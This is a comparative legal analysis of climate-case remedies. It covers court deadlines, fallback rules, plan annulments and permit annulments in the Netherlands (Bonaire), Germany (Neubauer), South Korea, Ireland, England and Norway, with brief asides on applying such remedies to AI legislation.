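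Greenpeace based its case on the view that the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement require each country to make a fair contribution. The court agreed that governments had deliberately designed the system so that each could be held responsible for part of a global problem. It therefore gave little weight to the state's argument that the Netherlands was already doing more than many other countries. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Urgenda* also helps Greenpeace, because it allowed judges to use widely supported but non-binding statements to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. Using such statements as evidence of what a human right requires is a smaller step than treating them as obligations, and the appeal may depend on which of these the district court did. The district court set no percentage, so its order depends less on the exact figures in those statements than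 the *Urgenda* order did.

The parties also disagree about the EU's goal of cutting emissions by at least 55% by 2030. Greenpeace regards it as legally enforceable, but the state's lawyer called it "no more than an obligation of effort" for an individual member state, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026), a news agency report on the appeal proceedings. Someone with an obligation of effort must try properly but does not break the law merely by failing, like a doctor whose patient dies despite good treatment.

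The wording of the EU goal supports the state, because the goal applies to the Union as a whole. EU law sets binding limits for each country in sectors such as transport, buildings and farming, but these do not cover the whole economy. Yet winning this argument would not help the state much. If neither EU law nor the Climate Act obliges the Netherlands to reach 55%, the country has no binding economy-wide target for 2030, which was one of the court's objections.

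### Obeying a judgment while appealing against it

The district court made its orders provisionally enforceable, so the 18-month period started immediately. The outgoing cabinet acknowledged this in February and left its successor to decide whether to appeal.

The new Dutch cabinet decided in April to appeal. In its letter of 10 April, it accepted that it had to carry out the orders in the meantime, but said it would ask the appeal court to suspend the mitigation order. Its reason was that the judgment required the targets to include international aviation and shipping, although the parties had never debated those emissions in court. Specialised UN organisations regulate both sectors, and the government thought national targets for them would not fit that system. It did not ask the court to suspend the adaptation order.

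Greenpeace Nederland argued in its *Briefing vonnis Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026) that an enforceable judgment obliged the state to start protecting people immediately. In July the Dutch government told the Senate, in its *Reactie op Briefing Greenpeace Nederland* (2026), that it would not discuss the substance of the briefing while the case was before the courts. Provisional enforceability obliged the government to act, but evidently did not make it explain its plans to Greenpeace, which had won the case.

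The same day, the climate and infrastructure ministers, Van Veldhoven-van der Meer and Karremans (2026), told the lower house that officials were preparing the bill and comparing options. They promised more details by the opening of parliament in September and an online public consultation on the new rules. MPs had cited the consultancy Kalavasta's estimate that current policy would miss the 55% goal by at least 6 megatonnes. The ministers replied that the cabinet would adopt further measures in spring 2027 if necessary.

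There had been more progress on adaptation. The government had published a draft national adaptation strategy that included the Caribbean islands, and hoped to adopt the final version, with an implementation programme, by the end of 2026. A local group had drawn up a climate plan for Bonaire with support from The Hague. But the Dutch fund for flood protection covers only the European Netherlands, and the ministers said no law yet allowed them to set flood safety standards for the islands. They promised a comparable level of protection suited to local conditions and agreed to look into permanent funding. It is hard to say how much of this the judgment caused, because the court recognised that the state had been taking good steps since 2023.

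On 28 July, six months after the judgment, the broadcaster NOS reported that the government was not taking the measures the court required (Quell, 2026, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*). Members of parliament then asked why the state had missed a six-month deadline for quantifying its remaining emissions. In September Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026) answered that there was no such deadline, because the court had confirmed on 18 March that the state had 18 months for this too. She was right about the deadline, but the state had still not published a calculation, and she saw no need to ask the government's scientific advisers for one.

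### Which comes first, the allowance or the targets?

The court had not prescribed a method, and the minister's answers showed how much that left open. The members of parliament assumed that the state would first work out its fair share of the world's remaining emissions and then set targets to stay within it. The minister planned to set targets first, using IPCC reports, and then calculate the fair share from them.

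The finance ministry had already tried the first approach, in a document that the district court cited. It took the global emissions that would leave a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C and gave the Netherlands a share in proportion to its population, ignoring past emissions. The IPCC put the global budget for a 50% chance at about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020. With about 0.22% of the world's population, the Netherlands would get

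500 billion × 0.0022 = 1.1 billion tonnes.

For a two-thirds chance, the global budget falls to 400 billion tonnes and the Dutch share to about 0.9 billion. Counting past emissions would reduce the Dutch share further.

The minister's approach can give a very different answer. If Dutch emissions fall in a straight line from their 2025 level to 55% below 1990 levels in 2030, and then in another straight line to zero in 2050, they will add up to about 1.5 billion tonnes from 2026 onwards. This total includes other greenhouse gases, so the comparison with the 1.1 billion tonnes is rough, but the country has already used well over half of that allowance since 2020. An allowance derived from the targets cannot show whether the targets are fair, because it will match them whatever they are. If the IPCC reports lead the government to set much stricter targets, the problem will be smaller, but the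 choice of method is still likely to be disputed.

### The appeal court's decision

On 24 November 2026 the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected most of the state's request and suspended the mitigation order only for aviation and shipping. Greenpeace had made no claim about these sectors because its lawyers thought national rules for them would be problematic, so the district court should not have included them in its order. The appeal judges saw no reason to suspend the rest, and targets for the remainder of the economy must still be in law by 28 July 2027, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*. Marieke Vellekoop, the director of Greenpeace Netherlands, accused the state of doing everything it could to delay climate action.

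By then almost ten of the 18 months had passed. The deadline kept running while the state sought a suspension, so the state had an incentive to keep preparing the bill in case it lost. This is a modest success for provisional enforceability compared with the years of inaction in *Urgenda*. But the incentive is limited, because the cabinet listed no penalty payment among the orders, whereas the court in Greenpeace's earlier nitrogen case had set one.

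On 4 December the government wrote to parliament about the suspension ruling and how the appeal would proceed (Dutch government, *Klimaatzaak Bonaire*, 2026). The appeal on the merits continues while the state prepares the law. A bill to amend the Climate Act needs advice from the Dutch Council of State and votes in both houses of parliament, which leaves little room for delay before July. If the law passes and the state later wins its appeal, the targets will remain in force until parliament repeals them.

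## Neubauer and the Korean climate case: a deadline for the legislature

The Dutch courts have had to work around a rule against ordering legislation. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court doesn't have this problem, because its main task is to review laws and it can strike them down. In 2021 it used one of its milder powers when it told parliament to amend the climate law by a certain date. South Korea's Constitutional Court made a similar ruling in 2024. The German parliament amended its law 16 months before the deadline, while the Korean parliament was six months late.

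### What the German court objected to

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly limits for each sector. For the years after 2030, it only required that in 2025 the government set falling annual limits by ordinance, a type of rule that ministers make under a statute. The complainants included German children, people living on or near the coast, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal.

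In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously held that the Act violated fundamental rights because it lacked adequate rules on emissions from 2031 onwards. It upheld the 55% target and the yearly limits up to 2030. The court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to enact the missing rules, and the existing provisions remained applicable.

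The court reasoned that the German constitution obliges the country to become climate neutral, so emissions before 2030 reduce how much people can emit later. If parliament allowed high emissions until then and planned nothing for afterwards, people in the 2030s might face sudden, severe limits on almost everything they do. The court held that fundamental rights protect freedom over time, so parliament must spread the burden fairly between generations.

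The complainants had also wanted the court to hold parliament to a carbon budget. The government's environmental advisory council had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, for a two-thirds chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C. Some complainants put the figure at 3.465 billion tonnes. By the council's estimate, emissions at the limits set in the Act would use up nearly the whole budget by 2030, and the rest would last barely another year. The court thought the calculation too uncertain to serve as an exact benchmark, so it did not find the 2030 target unlawful.

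The estimate still mattered because it showed a serious risk that very little of Germany's carbon budget would be left after 2030. That risk was enough for the judges to order parliament to plan ahead. If they had set a target themselves, as the Dutch courts did in *Urgenda*, they would have had to decide how large the budget was.

The court was more specific about what kind of rules parliament had to write. According to the full German text of the ruling, the Act's wording would have let the government set limits for only two more years, to 2032, and never return to the subject. A first decision in 2025 would also have come too late, because many factories and much infrastructure need more than five years' notice to change. Parliament had to set the size of the annual limits itself, or at least give ministers criteria for calculating them. Approving a government ordinance would not be enough,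 because the judges wanted a public debate about who would bear the burden. But they did not require figures up to 2050, since nobody could predict technology that far ahead and fixing a path too early might do harm.

One objection is that statutes are slow to change. In a 1978 decision about nuclear power, the German court had accepted that rigid rules can weaken protection where knowledge keeps advancing. In Neubauer, it replied that the climate rules had a different purpose, which was to give companies and households a reason to start developing alternatives. For that, they need to know the limits in advance.

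### Why the law stayed in force

A German statute that conflicts with the constitution is normally void. But if voiding it would create a situation even further from what the constitution requires, the court only declares the statute incompatible with the constitution.

The exception was needed here because the complaint was that the state had done too little. Striking down a law helps people when the law restricts them too much, but when it protects them too weakly, striking it down leaves them with even less protection. Without the provisions at issue, Germany would have had no overall limit on its emissions up to 2030, and it might have used up even more of its remaining budget. The rest of the Act would have stayed in force, but without its main targets.

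The order had no penalty or fallback rule, and the old provisions had no expiry date. If parliament had ignored the deadline, the 55% target would still have applied and the gap after 2030 would have remained.

### The response in 2021

Parliament responded to the decision within four months. The court published it on 29 April 2021, the cabinet agreed on a bill on 12 May, and the amending act dates from 18 August.

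| | Act of 2019 | After the 2021 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions by 2030 | 55% | 65% |
| Cut in emissions by 2040 | None | 88% |
| Climate neutrality | 2050 | 2045 |
| Limits after 2030 | Government ordinance, due in 2025 | A percentage in the Act for each year to 2040 |

The court had required only something like the last row. The new 2030 target went well beyond the order. It cut the emissions allowed in that year by more than a fifth, from 45% to 35% of the 1990 level.

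The judgment was one of several reasons for this. A federal election was due in September, and the Greens led some opinion polls in the weeks after the decision. EU leaders had also raised the EU's 2030 target from 40% to 55% in December 2020, so Germany would have had to do more anyway. The judgment probably explains the speed of the amendment and the annual figures for the 2030s better than it explains the rise to 65%. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe brought a constitutional complaint against the amended Act too.

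### The loosening of 2024

An amendment that came into force in July 2024 weakened the Act without changing its headline targets. Previously, if a sector such as transport exceeded its yearly limit, the ministry responsible had to propose an emergency programme. The amendment abolished these programmes and introduced yearly limits for the country as a whole. The government now has to take further measures only if official projections show Germany exceeding the overall limit in two consecutive years.

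A reasonable argument for this change is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a power station, so it makes sense to cut emissions wherever this is cheapest. But cars and boilers last for many years, and if people keep buying ones that burn fossil fuels, the hardest cuts will fall in the 2030s, which is close to the problem the court identified in 2021. In March 2026, lawyers in a case supported by Greenpeace cited official figures showing that emissions from transport and buildings had risen over the previous year.

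Several groups challenged the amendment in the Constitutional Court. SFV, an association that promotes solar energy, sought a remedy similar to the one used in 2021. It asked the judges to void the new rules or declare them incompatible with the constitution, and to set parliament another deadline. In its July 2024 complaint, Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) said it was not seeking an interim order because it assumed the court would decide faster than in the first case, which lasted from 2018 to 2021. By March 2026 the lawyers in the Greenpeace case still did not know when to expect a ruling.

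The second round could turn out differently even if the court uses the same reasoning. In 2021 it noted in parliament's favour that the advisory council had calculated the 6.7 billion tonnes for a limit of 1.75 °C, which was stricter than 2 °C. In a March 2026 submission, the environmental organisation Germanwatch (2026) cited a July 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which it said treated 1.5 °C as the legally relevant threshold under the Paris Agreement. If the German court agrees, a budget calculated for 1.75 °C will look too generous.

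On 30 November 2026, the environmental association BUND and other complainants from the 2021 case announced another complaint, this time about three laws (Rhein-Zeitung, *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, 2026).

### From a target to a programme

The Constitutional Court had also declined to examine whether Germany was doing enough to reach its 2030 target. It held that missing a target in the Act would break the Act but would not in itself violate the constitution. This left the question to the administrative courts, which check whether the government obeys ordinary statutes.

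Deutsche Umwelthilfe took the government to these courts over its climate programme of October 2023. The Act requires such programmes to list the government's planned measures for meeting the targets. In May 2024 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the government to add measures for the 2030 target and for individual sectors. The government appealed. The lower house of parliament had already passed the loosened Act in April, and it came into force two months after the ruling. The new version removed the basis for the sector part of the order, and both sides later agreed to drop that part.

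The rest of the order survived. In *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2026), the Federal Administrative Court held on 29 January 2026 that the 65% target binds the government, and that a programme must contain every measure needed to reach it. The government's own forecasts were enough to decide the case. Its measures would save 900 million tonnes by 2030, 200 million short of the 1,100 million needed. The government could not fill the gap by pointing to what companies, the German states or other EU countries might do, except where updated projections already reflected it.

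The judges therefore enforced a target that parliament had chosen. Parliament wrote 65% into the Act after the 2021 order, which did not require it to, and the administrative courts then treated the target like any other statutory duty. This is probably the order's most useful effect, although nobody could have relied on it in advance. If parliament had kept the 55% target, the same court could have enforced only 55%.

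The government is still free to choose its measures, replace them and update its forecasts, which makes the order difficult to enforce. For example, it could add a subsidy and predict that this will save 200 million tonnes. Anyone who doubts that forecast has to bring a new case, because the Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that courts cannot examine in enforcement proceedings whether a forecast uses sound methods and realistic assumptions.

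On 25 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed, the government adopted a new programme to replace the one challenged in court. The Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation, records that Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued again on 5 May, arguing that the new measures would not cut emissions by 65% by 2030 or 88% by 2040. Left-wing members of parliament cited official projections that the gap to the 2030 target was growing to 30 million tonnes, in a question recorded in the Bundestag's *Klimaschutzprogramm 2026 vor dem Hintergrund der absehbaren Verfehlung der Klimaziele* (2026). The previous programme was more than two years old when the final judgment came. If the second case takes as long, the courts will decide it in 2028, about two years before the 2030 deadline.

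### The Korean ruling and the missed deadline

South Korea's Framework Act on Carbon Neutrality had a gap much like Germany's. The Act aimed for neutrality by 2050, and a decree under it set a target of cutting emissions by 40% from 2018 levels by 2030, but the Act contained no figures for the years between 2030 and 2050. Hundreds of people brought four cases starting in 2020, according to Daum's *Carbon neutrality law violates basic rights*.

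On 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) held that Article 8(1) of the Act did not conform to the constitution, and gave the legislature until 28 February 2026 to amend it. Like the German court, it accepted the existing target for 2030 but objected to the lack of quantified targets after that year. BIICL's *Shifting the Mitigation Burden*, an analysis from a London research institute, explains that the Korean judges, unlike the German court, relied on the right to a healthy environment. The Korean judges also warned against passing an excessive burden to future generations.

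The Korean parliament missed its 18-month deadline. In June 2026 the climate minister, Kim Sung-whan, blamed disagreement between the parties and among ministries (김 2026, *김성환 기후장관 “탄소중립법 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야”*). He hoped to complete the law around the time of the regular autumn session.

The dispute was over whether to cut emissions by the same amount every year or to cut more at the start. Three weeks later the same journalist reported that the ministry was considering a compromise that would write ranges into the law instead of single figures (김, *기후부, 2040·2045년 감축목표 ‘범위형’ 검토…탄소중립법 절충안 되나*, 2026). A range could include both paths.

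Parliament adopted this solution on 26 August 2026, almost exactly two years after the ruling. The figures below are cuts from 2018 levels and come from *탄소감축 경로 법에 명시됐지만… 부담은 미래세대에* (2026), an article in the weekly magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21).

| Year | Lower end of the range | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53% | 61% |
| 2040 | 69% | 80% |
| 2045 | 84% | 90% |

The lower end follows a straight line from 2018 to zero emissions in 2050. By 2035, for example, 17 of the 32 years will have passed, so the cut is 17/32, or 53%. The upper end requires faster cuts early on. If emissions start at 60% of their 2018 level in 2030, move in straight lines between the target years and reach zero in 2050, the lower path allows about 6.2 times the country's 2018 emissions over those two decades. The upper path allows about 5 times, so the lower one allows roughly a quarter more.

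Korea's main regulations, including its emissions trading system, follow the lower figures. Companies may cut emissions faster but are not required to, and a coalition of climate groups called the upper figures a deception. In an earlier public consultation set up by parliament, 77.9% of a citizens' panel and 75% of a panel representing future generations preferred the faster start.

The law meets the narrower part of the ruling, because Korea now has quantified targets for the period after 2030. The government must also draw up an emissions-reduction roadmap every five years (최, 2026, *정부, 5년마다 탄소감축 로드맵 의무화*). It is less clear whether the law respects the court's warning about future generations. A straight line spreads the cuts evenly across the years, which supporters can call fair. But the later cuts are likely to be harder, and each year of higher emissions adds to the warming that younger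 people will live with. The court gave no figure for judging this, so opponents of the law would have to return to court to ask for one, or at least for a clearer test.

### When a legislature misses the date

The court's decision about the old law determines what happens if the legislature misses its deadline. The court can let the old law continue, let it lapse, or replace it with a temporary rule of its own.

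German courts have often taken the first course. In 2014 the Constitutional Court gave parliament until 30 June 2016 to amend the inheritance tax. Parliament missed the deadline, and the old rules continued to apply. Two weeks later the court announced it would take up the case again at the end of September. The two chambers agreed on a new law that autumn. The prospect of another hearing seems to have been enough, but it may have helped that both chambers wanted to keep the tax and knew the judges might soon stop them.

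The Constitutional Court went further in a dispute about the pay of civil servants with large families. The German constitution requires the state to pay its civil servants enough to support their families. In 1990 the court found that the supplements for third and later children were too small, and in 1998 it found that parliament had still not fixed this. It set a new deadline, the end of 1999, and this time added a fallback. If parliament missed the deadline, civil servants would be entitled from 1 January 2000 to 115% of a child's average social assistance needs for the third and each later child.

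A single sentence in the statute that governs the court gives it this power by letting it decide how its rulings take effect. Parliament raised the supplements, but some civil servants argued that the increase was not enough. In 2004 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that judges could use the formula to calculate what those civil servants were owed. The fallback had therefore turned an instruction to parliament into money that an individual could claim.

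Korea's abortion law shows what can happen when a provision lapses. In April 2019 the Constitutional Court held that the criminal ban on abortion went too far, and gave parliament until the end of 2020 to amend it. The government proposed allowing abortion up to 14 weeks, and up to 24 weeks in some circumstances, but parliament did not pass this or any other amendment. On 1 January 2021 the provisions punishing women and doctors lost their effect. Abortion was no longer a crime at any stage of pregnancy, but no new law set limits or regulated how women could obtain one. In 2024, after a woman posted a video about an abortion at 36 weeks, the health ministry asked the police to investigate a possible murder, because no abortion offence remained.

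The lapse at least removed the ban that the doctor who brought the case had challenged, but the lapse of a climate law would hurt the people who won. Article 8(1) was the statutory basis for Korea's 2030 target, and Daum reported in 2024 that it would remain in effect only until 28 February 2026. The English text of the ruling is less clear, since it keeps the provision in force "until its amendment" and then gives the deadline. If the provision did expire on that date, the 2030 target had no basis in statute for about six months. This probably mattered little in practice, because the government and parliament were still working on a replacement. But a parliament opposed to climate policy could have removed the target by doing nothing.

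The German order of 2021 avoided that danger by keeping the old limits in force indefinitely, but this meant parliament would lose nothing by waiting. A fallback rule could have dealt with both problems. The court might have ordered that, if parliament missed the deadline, the annual limits would fall in a straight line from the 2030 target to neutrality in 2050, or by 2.25 percentage points of the 1990 level each year. The court would have come close to setting a target itself, but parliament could have replaced the rule at any time, and both ends of the line were already in the Act. A court needs existing figures to base such a rule on, as the German court used social assistance rates for civil servants' pay. Suitable figures may be harder to find for a deadline on AI legislation.

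## The Irish case: quashing a plan for being vague

The German and Korean courts dealt with gaps in climate statutes. In Ireland, the statute required a specific plan for the years up to 2050, but the government published a vague one. The Supreme Court quashed the plan in 2020 without having to decide how far or how fast Irish emissions should fall.

The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment (FIE) brought the case, which the High Court dismissed in 2019. The Supreme Court then took the appeal, bypassing the Court of Appeal, partly because both sides accepted the science. Chief Justice Clarke gave the court's reasons on 31 July 2020 in *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v The Government of Ireland*.

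### What the 2015 Act required

Ireland's Climate Action and Low Carbon Development Act 2015 set the objective of moving to a "low carbon, climate resilient and environmentally sustainable economy" by the end of 2050. At least once every five years, the environment minister had to draft a national mitigation plan, consult the public and submit it to the government for approval. Section 4 required the plan to "specify" how the government proposed to achieve the objective, which policies the government thought necessary and what each minister would do in their field.

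The Act contained no emissions figure. FIE mainly objected that the 2017 plan expected emissions to rise at first, which would add to the cumulative total even if emissions reached zero on time. But the High Court had found that nothing in the Act required intermediate targets, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on this objection.

The government mainly argued that the plan was policy, so judges could check the procedure, such as whether the minister had consulted the public, but not the content. Clarke replied that policy becomes law once parliament puts it in a statute. The government could still decide how much farming should contribute compared with transport, and a court might have no power to review that choice. But he treated it as a legal question whether the plan "does what it says on the statutory tin", meaning whether it specified what section 4 required.

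The government also called the plan a living document that it would revise every five years. Clarke accepted this, but he did not think it made the document a five-year plan. The government adopted the plan in 2017, so it had to cover the 33 years to 2050, though it could give less detail for the 2040s than for the near future.

### The reasonable and interested reader

Clarke worked out how much detail was enough by looking at why parliament had asked for a plan. Parliament wanted the public to take part in making the plan and to know what the government intended. The plan therefore had to tell a "reasonable and interested" member of the public enough to judge whether it was realistic and whether they agreed with its policies. Someone who thought it required too much of farmers, for example, could then vote for a party with a different plan.

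A reader of the 2017 plan could not have done this. In the introduction, ministers wrote that it was not "prudent or even possible" to set out detailed policies for the whole period. The agriculture chapter promised further research into subjects such as beef genomics and why farmers do or don't join environmental schemes. Ministers hoped that new technology would remove carbon from the air, but gave no real indication of when they would use it or how much it might achieve. Clarke accepted that nobody could be sure about such things, but he still wanted the government's best current estimate, with any necessary qualifications.

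He also gave significant weight to the views of the Climate Change Advisory Council, an expert body created by the same Act. In 2018 the council reported that Irish carbon dioxide emissions were rising by 2 million tonnes a year when they needed to fall by 1 million, and that the country was "completely off course". This evidence fits the test a little awkwardly, because a plan can be clear and still fail. But if the official advisers could not see how Ireland would reach its objective, an ordinary reader was unlikely to see it either.

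In 2019, before the appeal, the government produced a more detailed climate plan. The new plan could not make the earlier one lawful, because the government had not held the public consultation that the Act required.

The test suits judges because the Irish court only had to compare a document with a statute, whereas the Dutch courts in *Urgenda* had to derive a minimum emissions cut from the scientific and diplomatic record. The result is still hard to predict, since the High Court judge had read the same plan and thought it specific enough. A government could also pass the test with a clear, detailed plan that relied on technology unlikely to work, because the court left it to voters to object.

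### Why the rights claims failed

FIE had argued that the plan also violated the rights to life and bodily integrity in the Irish constitution, and Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court did not decide these claims, because Irish law normally lets claimants rely only on their own rights, and FIE, as a company, has no life or body to protect.

Irish judges had made exceptions for people who could not realistically sue, such as prisoners with psychiatric illnesses, but almost anyone in Ireland could have brought the climate claim. FIE's only real explanation for suing in its own name was that it wanted to protect individuals from paying legal costs if they lost. Irish and Dutch law differ most on this point, because Dutch law had allowed Urgenda to invoke residents' rights.

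Clarke also refused to recognise a constitutional right to a healthy environment. He wrote that such a right was unnecessary if it added nothing to the right to life, and that nobody had defined what it might add. He did not rule out that an individual could win a climate case based on established rights.

The remedy therefore depended entirely on the statute. Clarke noted that there might have been a real question about whether a court could review a similar plan that the government had published purely as policy. Relying on a statutory duty makes quashing fairly easy to defend against the complaint that judges are making policy, because they are enforcing a duty that parliament created. But parliament can take the remedy away by repealing the duty, and a court cannot use it where no such duty exists, such as in an AI case in a country with no statute requiring an AI plan.

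### From mitigation plans to carbon budgets

The court annulled the plan but set no date for a new one, and the government never wrote another national mitigation plan. In July 2021 parliament amended the Act to require a climate action plan every year instead. The amendment also introduced carbon budgets, which limit the country's total emissions over five years, and required the first two to be consistent with a 51% cut in emissions between 2018 and 2030.

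The first budget allows 295 million tonnes for 2021–2025, or 59 million a year on average. The second allows 200 million tonnes for 2026–2030, or 40 million a year. If Ireland exceeds one budget, the next shrinks by the same amount. The government also set a ceiling for each sector, such as transport and agriculture. The Climate Action Plan 2023, published in December 2022, was the first to follow the new budgets.

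The Law Society of Ireland's *Bear necessities* describes the 2021 amendments as partly a response to the case. It is hard to say how large a part the case played, because the three parties that formed a government in June 2020 had already agreed on carbon budgets and a 51% cut over the decade, a month before the judgment. The ruling may have had more influence on how officials wrote the plans, because they now knew a court might read them closely. The Law Society also reports that Germany's highest court and the High Court of England and Wales relied on the Irish reasoning in later climate judgments.

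### The challenge to the 2023 plan

FIE went back to court over the Climate Action Plan 2023. The Climate Litigation Database's *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Government of Ireland* sets out its three arguments:

- The government had not "ensured" that the plan was consistent with the carbon budgets.
- The plan left out actions needed to keep within the budgets and the sector ceilings, or to correct a projected failure to do so.
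- The list of actions attached to the plan did not specify the measures required for the first budget period.

In practice, FIE wanted the government to say how many tonnes of emissions its measures would save, and to add more measures if the total was too small.

The High Court dismissed the case on 7 February 2025. Judge Richard Humphreys found "considerably more detail" in this plan than in the one the Supreme Court had quashed (The Irish Times, *High Court rejects environmental group's challenge to Government's 2023 climate plan*, 2025). He thought it contained enough figures for a reasonable person to assess whether it was likely to work (Decisis, *State's climate action plan 2023 upheld despite concerns over emissions reductions*). FIE had pointed to critical reports by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Advisory Council, but the judge also wanted expert evidence and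 said the group had not engaged with the plan's detail.

The evidence had been simpler in 2020, because showing that a lay reader cannot follow a plan does not require an expert. Once a government publishes figures, a claimant has to show what is wrong with them, and the government holds most of the data and models. A successful vagueness claim can therefore make the next case harder to win.

In March 2026 the Court of Appeal also ruled against FIE. The group had argued that "ensure" meant the minister must make it virtually certain that the plan was consistent with the carbon budgets. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the ruling means that measures need a realistic evidential basis and must be capable of cutting emissions by roughly the projected amount if the government carries them out in full. They may depend on continuing research if it has a realistic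 chance of success. The court did not require proof for each measure, because climate policy develops over time.

The plan was out of date by then, but the Court of Appeal heard the case anyway because a one-year plan would otherwise always expire before the courts could finish with it. The result still matters for current policy because later plans carry over actions from 2023, as Irish Legal News' *Climate Action Plan challenge reaches Supreme Court* points out.

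### How much quantification is owed

The Supreme Court heard FIE's appeal on 2 December 2026. According to Irish Legal News' *Government plan faces Supreme Court test today in landmark climate case*, the judges have to consider how much explanation, justification and quantification a government must give to show that its plan is consistent with the carbon budgets.

Suppose a government plans to get more people to drive electric cars. If it only promises to encourage them, nobody can tell whether its measures add up to the cuts it needs. If it says electric cars will save 400,000 tonnes of emissions a year by 2030, a reader can add that figure to the other savings but cannot check it. If it also explains that it expects 200,000 more electric cars, each saving 2 tonnes a year, a reader can compare the forecast with actual sales and would know by about 2027 if it was too optimistic.

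The last version is the most useful but also the hardest to produce. Many measures overlap, for example when a carbon tax and a subsidy both persuade the same person to buy the same car. Some, such as advice to farmers, have effects that nobody can estimate well. If judges insisted on a precise figure for every measure, ministers might drop useful ones or invent numbers for them. It would be more sensible to ask for figures where officials can reasonably produce them and an explanation where they can't.

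Ireland's results have been poor. In May 2026 the EPA warned that the country would achieve only around half of its 51% target for 2030 even if it implemented every planned measure. A cut of about 25% would leave emissions in 2030 roughly one and a half times as high as the target allows. In June the climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, admitted that Ireland would not keep within its carbon budgets to 2030. The government had still not published its plan for 2026 by the day of the hearing.

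This makes the Court of Appeal's test look generous, though it doesn't prove that the 2023 plan was unlawful, because a court normally judges a decision on what the government knew at the time. Under that test, a court considers what the measures would save if the government carried them out in full, and the EPA made the same assumption about the measures planned by 2026.

### What British ministers had to know

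Claimants have challenged climate plans in other countries, including Canada, where a suit over the plan for 2030 is pending. England offers the closest comparison. The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 also sets five-year carbon budgets. A minister must prepare policies that he or she considers will enable the country to meet them, and then report to Parliament. English judges have therefore looked closely at what the minister knew when he or she decided the policies were good enough.

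Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project first challenged the UK's Net Zero Strategy of 2021. Officials had calculated that its policies would deliver about 95% of the emissions cuts needed to meet the carbon budget for 2033–2037. They had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, or properly explained how the rest would be achieved. In July 2022 the High Court held that the minister could not lawfully decide without this information, and that Parliament should also have received more of it. The strategy stayed in place, but the court gave the government until the end of March 2023 to produce a lawful report.

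The government published a new plan, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, just in time. Its quantified policies covered 97% of the cuts needed for the same budget. The three organisations sued again, this time over delivery risk, which is the chance that a policy cuts emissions by less than expected because, for example, the money runs out or too few people take part.

In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State* (2024), the High Court found that the minister had assumed every policy would work in full, which his officials' advice did not support. It also found that he had too little information about the risks to individual policies. The assumption mattered because the plan left no margin for shortfalls. If the policies had delivered 90% of their expected savings on average, the total would have been 87% of what the UK needed.

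The court ordered another plan within 12 months, by May 2025, and later extended the deadline to October. The government published the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan on 29 October 2025. Labour had taken office two months after the judgment with its own energy policies, so the ruling can explain little of any increase in ambition.

English law is stricter than the Irish Court of Appeal about whether a plan's measures will be carried out. The Irish judges asked what measures could achieve if fully implemented, while the English judge criticised a minister for assuming full implementation without good evidence. The English approach also makes it easier for claimants to win, because they can show that the minister's briefing papers left something out and don't have to prove through experts that the plan will fail. The Irish Supreme Court could strengthen the test for plans, without requiring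 certainty, by asking whether ministers had considered how likely their main measures were to succeed.

The English courts have also set deadlines. The Irish order of 2020 had none, and the Irish government took 15 months to publish a new climate action plan. The British government met the first English deadline and, after an extension, the second. The English orders combine two remedies, since the judge finds the plan unlawful for lack of information and then sets the kind of deadline that the German court gave its parliament.

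How much a court can demand still depends on the wording of the statute. The duty on adapting to climate change in the 2008 Act is worded differently, and requires a programme setting out the government's objectives, proposals and timescales (PTSR, 2025). The High Court rejected a challenge to the third programme in October 2024, although the official climate advisers had concluded that it fell far short of what was needed.

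### Annulling permits in Norway

On 13 November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to permits. The government had approved development plans for two North Sea oil fields, Breidablikk and Tyrving, and for Yggdrasil, a North Sea area with three fields. Greenpeace Nordic and the youth organisation Natur og Ungdom argued that the environmental assessments were incomplete. The assessments covered emissions from building and running the fields, but left out the much larger emissions from burning the oil and gas after companies sold it.

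According to the court's own summary, Høyesterett's *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), all 11 judges held that the EU directive on environmental assessment, which is part of Norwegian law, requires the state to assess these emissions and their effect on global warming before it approves a field. They also agreed that officials must consider whether a project is compatible with Norway's duties to act on climate change. They did not require an estimate of the specific harm from the warming, or a comparison with the remaining carbon budget, as the organisations had wanted.

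The judges ruled six to five that officials must also count the emissions from all the other fields that Norway has already approved. This decided the case, because the ministry had later assessed the three projects' combustion emissions, when it chose not to reverse its approvals. The minority thought this had repaired the mistake.

The majority's view matters because officials could dismiss almost any oil and gas field as negligible if they looked at it alone. By the IPCC's central estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so a field whose oil and gas release 100 million tonnes would add about 0.00005 °C. If officials have to consider each field alongside all the others, they can no longer treat the total as someone else's decision.

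Annulling the permits had a much milder effect in this case than the remedy suggests. It sounds more drastic than annulling a plan, since an oil company cannot lawfully operate without a permit. But Høyesterett explained that the permits do not automatically lapse, because the oil companies were not parties to the appeal. The ministry has to reconsider the approvals using a proper assessment. Ten days later, Norway's News in English's *Energy minister can still develop Norway's oil and gas industry* (2026) reported that the fields could continue to operate.

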